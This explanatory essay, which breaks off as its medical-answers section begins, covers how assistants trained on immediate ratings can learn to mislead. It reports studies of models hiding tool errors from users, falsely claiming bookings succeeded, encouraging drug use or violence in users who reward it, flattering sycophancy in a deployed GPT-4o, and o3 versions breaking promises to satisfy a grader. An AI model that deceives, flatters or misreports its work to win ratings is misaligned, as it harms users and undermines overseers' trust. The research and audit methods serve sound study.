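# Immediate Ratings and Later Consequences in Training AI Assistants

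## What a single-turn rating records and what it leaves out

An AI assistant is a program that responds to written requests. It explains, drafts, recommends and writes code, and some assistants also carry out tasks such as editing files or placing orders. It uses a language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers build the model in broadly two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, which covers all later training, they turn this text predictor into something that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large pretrained model completed the sentence with George W. Bush's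 name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and scattered calendar entries. A post-trained model gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

During post-training, a person reads a response and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. This score or preference is an immediate rating, given before anyone acts on it. The downstream outcome is what happens to the user after acting, or not acting, on the response. Lambert credits training on immediate ratings with much of ChatGPT's success at its release in late 2022, and developers still rely on them. How far that reliance is justified depends on how well the ratings predict downstream outcomes.

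### One exchange, in order

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set up a simulated shop that makes a convenient specimen. A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the specifications of the three sets on offer and the shopper cannot. Events then run in this order:

1. The shopper asks which sets have 8K resolution (the prompt).
2. The assistant replies that two of them do (the response).
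3. The shopper, pleased, gives the assistant a high score (the rating).
4. The shopper buys one of the two (the action).
5. The set turns out not to have 8K resolution (the outcome).

The false reply is based on a sample dialogue from the study, in which a model fine-tuned on immediate ratings said that two of the three options met the 8K requirement when none did. The shopper rates the reply before seeing what follows, so the rating can reflect the reply's tone, its clarity and how well it seems to fit the request, but only the shopper's expectations about what happens afterward.

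Training usually has the same cut-off as a single-turn rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, an agent acts, the world changes, the agent acts again, and rewards accumulate. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. For assistants, Lambert explains, one prompt and one response normally make up a complete episode. The response leads to no later state, and the reward covers the whole text at once. There are no later rewards to discount, so developers leave discounting out. They can treat a long conversation as a longer episode, but the episode still ends with a message, before any later result such as a delivery.

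Foresight value is how good a rater expects the outcome to be, based on beliefs that the response may have shaped. Hindsight value is how good the outcome is, judged once a real or simulated outcome is known. The false claim about 8K raises the foresight value of the exchange but doesn't improve the television. An honest reply that no set qualifies might get a lower immediate rating, but it would leave the shopper better off than a purchase that fails the one requirement that mattered.

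Liang and colleagues compared ratings given before and after buyers learned the outcome of their purchases, using a mock shop with 200 online participants. Half of them consulted an assistant fine-tuned on immediate ratings, which a second language model had supplied in place of people. Each participant questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated again. The average fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55, as one would expect when some buyers find that they chose well and others that they did not. The other participants used an assistant trained by a different method, and their average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. An early rating therefore need not mislead, but the two assistants' first ratings were too similar for a developer to tell from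 them which one to ship.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Developers collect immediate ratings in several forms. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some studies ask for a score from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, most training uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and marks a scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, the scale had eight points, which rules out ties, and the researchers then kept only which response the rater preferred. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, labeled "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert warns that the chosen response is often not correct, since it is only the better of the two and both may be wrong.

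To train on thousands of such labels, a developer needs a number for each response. The standard route is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and ties the chance that a rater prefers A to B to the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and 75 choose A. The difference d between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% preference gives ln 9, about 2.20. Only the difference has meaning, because scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the 75 votes exactly as well as scores of 51.10 and 50. A high score by itself is therefore no evidence of a good answer.

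A reward model is trained on ratings to predict the score a new response would get. Developers usually make one by fitting a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the training loss is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the model gives the rejected response a much higher score. In the 75–25 example, the average loss is 0.69 if the model scores A and B equally, 0.56 if their scores differ by 1.10, and 0.80 if they differ by 3. Training therefore pushes the difference towards 1.10, which reproduces the raters' split.

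Now suppose A and B are both false replies to the television shopper, and A is more warmly written. If 75 raters in 100 still prefer A, every number above stays the same, because the formula uses only how often people prefer one text to another, not whether either is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and recommends judging it partly by its downstream behaviour.

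The formula also makes simplifying assumptions about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single score captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and raters are interchangeable. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the score differences add up to 2.20 and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, whether or not any rater has compared them. The guide notes that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Better statistical methods can correct some of these problems, but they cannot supply information that the raters lacked when they chose.

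RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that score well with raters or a reward model. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first teach the model to answer in a question-and-answer format, using about 10,000 examples. They then train a reward model on preference data, for which InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts. Finally, they have the assistant respond to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), score each response with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty, weighted by β, grows as the assistant moves away from its starting point. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step, and people never read most of the responses it scores.

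Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to its rejected partner, with both measured against the starting model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward model, but replaces a response's score with β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed. Both methods therefore aim at the same solution. With β at 1, a 75% preference for A over B triples the odds of the assistant producing A instead of B. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by nine. Lambert reports that RLHF with a reward model tends to perform slightly better, while the direct method is simpler and takes less computation. The choice between them hardly matters for the question of outcomes, since both start from the same labels.

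### Answers that only events can check

For some requests, a reader's immediate judgement is almost enough. Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the only way to tell which poem is better is to read both and see which is more pleasing. Readers can check other answers on the spot, for example by redoing a sum or comparing a rewritten email with the original to see whether the meaning has changed.

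A purchase is different because the deciding facts lie outside the text. The shopper can judge how plausible the reply sounds, but has to check the television itself to know whether it has 8K resolution. Similarly, a command that deletes old customer records from a database may look tidy to a reader and still remove rows that the accounts department needs at the end of the year. A skilled rater could run the command on a copy first and observe a small outcome, but a rater who only reads it observes none. Advice to leave a job and retrain is the hardest to judge from the text, because its result takes years to appear and depends on the labour market, the person's health and luck, and people may never agree on whether the advice was good.

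These cases have no sharp boundaries, and where an answer falls depends on the reader as well as the subject. An electrician can check wiring advice that a tenant has to take on trust. Two thumbs-up ratings on the same response may therefore rest on different evidence, and the label doesn't record that difference.

### Why outcomes are missing from ratings

The outcomes of an assistant's advice often arrive too late for the schedule on which preference data is collected. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the hope of a visibly better model by the fourth or fifth delivery. The data also works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. The outcome of restaurant advice is known the same evening and could fit such a schedule, but the outcome of career advice is known only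 long after the model that gave it has been retired.

Even a quick outcome usually goes unrecorded. Much preference data comes from paid raters, who aren't buying a television or cleaning a database themselves, so steps 4 and 5 never take place. Real users do act, but after the chat has ended. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Privacy rules limited the study to single transcripts, which often didn't show what users went on to do, so it mainly rated the potential for harm rather than actual harm. The exceptions were conversations in which users reported back. Some regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

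Even a recorded outcome would be hard to interpret, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A user who follows career advice and does well might have done well anyway. In the mock shop, buyers learned whether their choice met the requirement, but people who decided not to buy learned nothing new, so their second rating could not reflect a good television they had passed up. The researchers could judge these decisions better because they had written the specifications. They scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. A shopper who spends 1,000 dollars when a suitable item was available for 600 scores 0.6. That calculation requires a full list of the alternatives, which is available in a simulated shop but not for decisions in a user's life.

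Developers also cannot ethically bring about some outcomes just to observe them. The quickest way to find out whether a rater has approved dangerous medical advice would be to let the rater follow it. Liang and colleagues refer to the "material and ethical difficulties" of exposing real people to real consequences, and these difficulties are greatest where a mistaken rating would do the most harm.

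### What else goes into training

Human ratings are only one of the signals used to train current assistants. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Where no such check exists, they often use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a single score. AI feedback replaces the human preference label with a model's, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way around the cost of human labelling. Developers also train on text that stronger models have written, and in distillation they train one model to match the outputs of another.

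Some training material involves no rating. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its assistant, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic has also reported better-aligned behaviour after training on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems acting admirably.

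None of this has replaced human ratings. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that synthetic preferences perform about as well. Most of the substitutes, such as a model that applies a rubric or picks the better of two answers, also score a response before anyone has acted on it. Verifiable rewards go further, because they test the answer against something other than an opinion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls them reliable, but they need results that a machine can check, which excludes most advice. Even for code, the tests run before the user puts the program to use.

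## How training on immediate ratings can reward convincing answers over correct ones

Many rater mistakes do little harm to training. Suppose raters who compare a correct answer with a wrong one pick the wrong one 20% of the time, through lapses of attention unrelated to the text. The reward model then learns a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the correct answer. More careful raters would have produced a wider gap, but the correct answer still scores higher, and no style of writing earns extra score.

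The harm comes from rating mistakes that depend on features of the text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that people rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. An assistant can write more assertively or at greater length whether or not it has the right answer.

### How training finds the raters' errors

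Suppose an assistant knows nothing useful about a question with two possible answers, so it picks the right one half the time. At the start, one response in five is fluently argued and the rest are halting. Hurried raters prefer the fluent response 75% of the time, whether or not it is right. With β at 1, that preference triples the odds of a fluent response, as in the earlier example, and raises the share of fluent responses from 20% to 43%. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.5, the share reaches 69%. Half the responses are still wrong, but at β = 0.5 the share that are both fluent and wrong has risen from 10% to 35%, and the average score has gone up.

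Nobody in this example wants to mislead anyone. Each adjustment makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever the higher-scoring responses have in common, so over thousands of prompts it develops a strong habit from the raters' mild bias.

The calculation assumes that the assistant cannot become more accurate. If it could find the right answer, and raters could recognise one at least some of the time, training would raise accuracy along with fluency. The balance would depend on which improved the score more for the same amount of change to the assistant. Much of the argument over the evidence depends on this assumption.

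Wen and colleagues separate three things that a developer might measure: whether a response is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the automatic score used in training to approximate that person's judgement. If a flawed response gets a high automatic score but would not persuade a person, the flaw is usually easy to see. For example, a summarising model trained on a crude scoring formula produced barely readable summaries. A flawed response that also persuades people is more dangerous, because a developer who spot-checks it may miss the same flaws the raters missed.

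### Judges with a time limit

To test whether ordinary training produces such responses, Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

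The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the other on preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Human judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

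Real people then judged 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from before or after training. Approval rose in all three runs, but correctness barely changed.

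| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

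The false positive rate here is the share of wrong responses that judges accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run and by 18.3 in programming. After training in that reading run, 58.5% of the judges' yes-or-no verdicts were wrong, which is worse than guessing.

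The judges' written reasons help explain the change. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending A and end by defending B. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that judges found persuasive. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. One program from a trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain this.

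Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness directly. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only a little or fell, and false positives increased far less. The problem therefore came from which errors the reward could detect, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The same experiment with the full story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. They reran the reading task with the published code and at first got the same pattern of rising training scores and slightly falling accuracy. They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B depending on the model, in about 98% of answers.

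They traced the cause to the models' inputs. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the story at all. It scored the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could pick up how an argument read but could not check it against the story. The model in training could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised one. These are almost exactly the conditions of the calculation above, in which only fluency can improve.

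Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, so that both models could be given the full story. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the training score rose with it. In the original run, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

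They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing information, which goes a little further than their evidence. In another run, they kept the new model and the new instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising score and falling accuracy did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed part of the problem, and they did not test which. The full story clearly made the model more accurate, but it is less certain why the old setup produced misleading arguments.

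The researchers acknowledge other limits to the re-examination. They repaired only one of the three runs, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. The missing human study matters because a model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has checked whether people would catch them more or less often than before training. For programming, the researchers found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not run a repaired version of that task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

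The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the article is a fair stand-in for weak human supervision. They added that popular training software commonly truncates texts, that companies with less computing power may have to accept this, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presents its method as standard but doesn't mention these design choices.

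The reply has some force as a defence of the experiment, but less as a defence of the paper's broader claim. The experiment shows that a model can learn persuasive habits from a reward that doesn't measure truth, and that these habits also convince people who have the passage in front of them. It doesn't show how large the effect would be if the developer gave the model and the reward model the relevant text, as a competent developer would try to do. The size of the effect in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements is unknown. The 24-point figure is best read as what can happen in a setup that lacks the relevant text, and how to interpret the 18-point figure for programming is an open question.

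### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful developer can't always show raters everything, because an assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The rater sees only a trace of the work, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then estimates how good the result is on average under that belief, which is a foresight value, and tends to prefer whichever piece of work has the higher estimate. Standard RLHF treats that preference as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited data it selects the assistant whose work looks best to the rater.

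Write J for the true average value of an assistant's work and J_obs for its average value as it looks to the rater. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the assistant that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the one that is best, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. A higher E⁺ means the assistant scores well by leaving the rater with too good an impression, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. A lower E⁻ means it wins credit by displaying its work at the expense of the work itself, which they call overjustification. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's results and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

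Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. For illustration, suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failed one with a visible error −5, a failed one with a hidden error −6 and an untouched system 0, and that installation succeeds half the time. If the assistant shows its errors, the true and apparent averages are both 0.5. If it hides them, the true average is 0, but a user who finds nothing in the log cannot tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted. If the user thinks an empty log means a 30% chance of a hidden failure, they will value that outcome at −1.8, and the average will appear to be 2.1. Hiding errors looks better to the user than showing them unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

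Distrust is therefore a partial defence, but too much of it causes another problem. In a companion example, a user who is suspicious of every quiet log teaches the assistant to produce long, unwanted reports of successful installations. A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid its failures would correct for this, and the gap between J_obs and J would disappear, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also tested a learning method that takes the rater's beliefs into account. In simulations of the two examples, it found the truly best behaviour in three cases out of four, while standard RLHF found it in none. However, the method needs a precise description of what the rater believes. The same analysis covers direct preference optimisation.

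The theorem concerns an idealised rater, unlimited data, and observations that involve no chance. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect this to make the problem at least as bad. The existence of the incentive is about as well established as a claim of this kind can be. Its strength depends on how much the rater misses and how heavily training optimises for ratings, and the theorem doesn't quantify either.

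### Thumbs from users

Users who press a thumbs-up button often see as little as Lang's imagined rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that user feedback is also easier to exploit than feedback from paid raters, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about what will please that user. A model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its response, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average.

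They tested the idea by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained on them using a method that learns from single ratings and doesn't need preference pairs.

One of the four kinds of conversation involved booking tickets with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded or casting doubt on whether they should make the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users did so, it learned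 to identify them from details in their background and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The remedies the researchers tried had mixed results. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training material, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly. In the booking task this stopped the false claims of success, but the model began talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, because most never include the kind of user the model had learned to exploit.

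All of this was simulated, and the researchers chose conversations in which they expected trouble. They concede that one of the four kinds of conversation, in which users act on harmful advice and then rate the assistant more highly, is unrealistic. The results therefore show what training does when users reward bad advice, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but that evidence is now weaker. Carroll, a lead author of the simulation study and a co-author of the re-examination, doesn't seem to have changed his mind about user feedback. He and his co-authors write in the re-examination that such misleading behaviour has already occurred in production systems optimised for user feedback.

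The best-documented case in a product is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users. Users found the updated model strikingly flattering, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

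OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had given too much weight to "short-term feedback", and it promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily in future. Its longer post of 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It also saw signs that the model's memory of earlier conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

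OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. The company tried the update on a small group of users and compared it with the existing version using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results were good, but most of these measures are themselves immediate ratings, so the test could miss the same problems as the training signal it was meant to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release, and it went ahead because users in the trial liked the model.

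This episode shows that the problem can reach a widely used product despite a large company's usual checks. It's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Its account also suggests that immediate ratings can be fairly safe as one signal among several, since the earlier mixture of signals had kept flattery down. OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

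### Models that track the grader

In all the cases so far, a model could have picked up habits that please raters without any concept of a rater. A more capable model might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In training, such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers want, except where the grader rewards something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards one thing and a developer or user community that wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more closely each copy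 follows the preferences its documents give the grader, rather than those of the developer or users, the more the model is seeking reward.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. The gap was much smaller for the early version, at 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to choose whether to falsify a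 report.

The later versions also sided more with the grader on pure style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the balance changed comparatively little over the run, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. Separately, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, a form of reward hacking, followed the grader far more than the original model did. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

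The main evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from tests of intermediate versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. Because the grader was an automated one that scores code, the experiments don't show that a model would treat human raters in the same way. They do suggest that long training against an automatic grader can teach a model to put what the grader rewards ahead of what its developers want, which matters to developers who hope to replace human raters with automatic checks.

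## How to estimate the share of well-rated answers that later prove wrong

A developer who suspects that raters approve convincing errors can estimate the approved-but-wrong share, which is the fraction of approved responses that later prove wrong or harmful. This share is easy to confuse with two more familiar rates. A model's error rate is the fraction of all its answers that are wrong, approved or not. The raters' false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues measured, is the fraction of wrong answers that raters approve. Neither rate alone is enough to work out how likely a highly rated answer is to be wrong.

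### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers (680) and 40% of the 150 wrong ones (60). Of the 740 approved answers, 60 are wrong, or 8.1%. The assistant's overall error rate is 15%, and the raters' false positive rate is 40%.

Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, and raters approve 64% of them. Wen and colleagues found a rise of that size in their first reading run. Raters now approve 96 wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that prove wrong rises to 12.4%, although the assistant is as accurate as before. Overall approval rises from 74% to 77.6%, so a developer who watched only the ratings would record an improvement.

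The general formula is

share = e·f / (e·f + (1 − e)·t)

where e is the error rate, f is the fraction of wrong answers that raters approve, and t is the fraction of right answers that they approve. If f equals t, the share is simply e. In the example that would be 15%, and an approved answer would be no safer than one picked at random. Raters who approve 40% of wrong answers cut the risk nearly in half. Raters who approve 64% cut it by about a sixth.

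The share also depends heavily on the subject, because the assistant makes more errors in some subjects than in others. If the original raters, who approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, rate a field where the assistant gets only half its answers right, a third of the answers they approve will be wrong. If the assistant errs only 2% of the time, the share is 2% even when raters approve everything. A better model can therefore lower the share while the ratings remain useless for finding the remaining errors.

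### How to run an audit

Before anyone checks an answer, the auditor has to write down what counts as approved and what counts as wrong. Approval might mean a thumbs-up or a score of 4 or 5. With preference pairs, the auditor has to check the chosen response by itself.

The estimate can depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, examined four models' answers to people whose partners were using technology to monitor or harass them. They judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. An auditor who counted only false statements would not record a missing warning as an error.

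The auditor then draws a random sample of approved answers. This is enough to estimate the share, but the auditor can also use a smaller sample of disapproved and unrated answers to check whether approved answers are wrong less often. Rare, high-stakes topics need extra sampling, so the auditor must weight each topic by its actual share of approved answers when calculating the overall figure. If 95% of approved answers concern everyday matters and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 5% concern medicine and 20% of those are wrong, the overall share is 5.75%. Giving the two topics equal weight would produce 12.5%.

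*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of this kind of sampling. The researchers chose 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and balanced them by popularity, age and type. Answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, contained incorrect information for 45% of the popular questions and 58% of the unpopular ones. An audit of only popular questions would therefore have understated the model's error rate.

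Precise estimates take a lot of labour. If 32 of 400 approved answers prove wrong, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8.1% to 12.4% between two versions of a model, the auditor needs about 780 approved answers from each version. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours labelling 517 answers, or 25 minutes each. At that pace, comparing two versions would take about 650 person-hours.

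Each sampled answer goes to a checker who doesn't know how it was rated. Sometimes a later event shows whether the answer was right, as when a television arrives and turns out not to have 8K resolution, and the checker only has to record it. Otherwise an expert has to judge the answer, and should not know who wrote it either. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked physicians to assess answers written by doctors and by an AI model. Physicians who didn't know the source found the two about equally accurate, while those who did rated the AI answers much lower.

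Experts also disagree. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, three evaluators looked for factual errors in the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found errors in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also reported errors in 17% of the physicians' answers. An audit therefore needs several checkers per answer and a way to settle disputes, and it helps to include some human answers for comparison. Clearer rules can also reduce disagreement. Two members of Kabir's team began with an agreement score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement, and reached 0.83 after rewriting their labelling guide.

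Even a good checker can distort the estimate when errors are rare. Suppose 8% of approved answers are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of those but also marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong. The measured error rate will be 6.4% plus 4.6%, or 11%. An auditor who has tested the checker on answers already known to be right or wrong knows both rates and can use them to calculate the true 8%.

Developers can also test whether a model's explanations lead raters to accept wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares raters' verdicts on an answer shown alone with their verdicts on the same answer shown with the model's explanation. If raters reject a wrong answer alone but accept it with its explanation, the explanation has raised the false positive rate.

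### Why users' own reports come out too low

Asking users later whether an answer held up would cost much less than using experts, but it can underestimate the share of wrong answers. If 81 of 1,000 approved answers are wrong, half the users with sound answers might reply, but only a quarter of those with wrong answers, because some of the others have given up on the assistant. The developer would then receive about 460 replies about sound answers and 20 about wrong ones, for an apparent share of 4.2% instead of 8.1%. If only half of those 20 users had discovered the mistake, the apparent share would fall to 2.1%, about a quarter of the true share.

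These figures are invented, and some of the bias could run the other way, since people harmed by an answer may be especially likely to complain. The original ratings are also selective, because only some users press a thumbs button. If people who know a subject press it more often than novices do, the ratings come disproportionately from those best able to spot an error. Novices who accept the same kind of answer without rating it would then be worse off than the audit suggests. Sampling unrated answers as well helps show how they differ from rated ones, but it cannot show what the users who left them unrated believed.

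The failure to notice errors is probably the hardest of these problems to fix, because long use of an assistant doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it if its mistakes stay hidden. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one.

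Outside the laboratory, many people don't seem to look for mistakes. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used an AI model for their own real legal matter. Only 17.3% described checking the advice independently, for example against a legal source, with a professional or by asking a second model. In 30 of the 153 discussions, users asked other Reddit users about the advice early enough for the replies to affect what they did. The true proportion who checked may be higher, because some people may have checked without mentioning it. The outcomes are also self-reported, and a user who wins a dispute with the help of a bad argument has no reason to report an error.

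### Medical answers

No study gives a general rate for how often well-rated answers from current assistants prove wrong. The closest evidence comes from small studies, each on a single topic. Most report approval and accuracy separately, so calculating the share takes an extra step.

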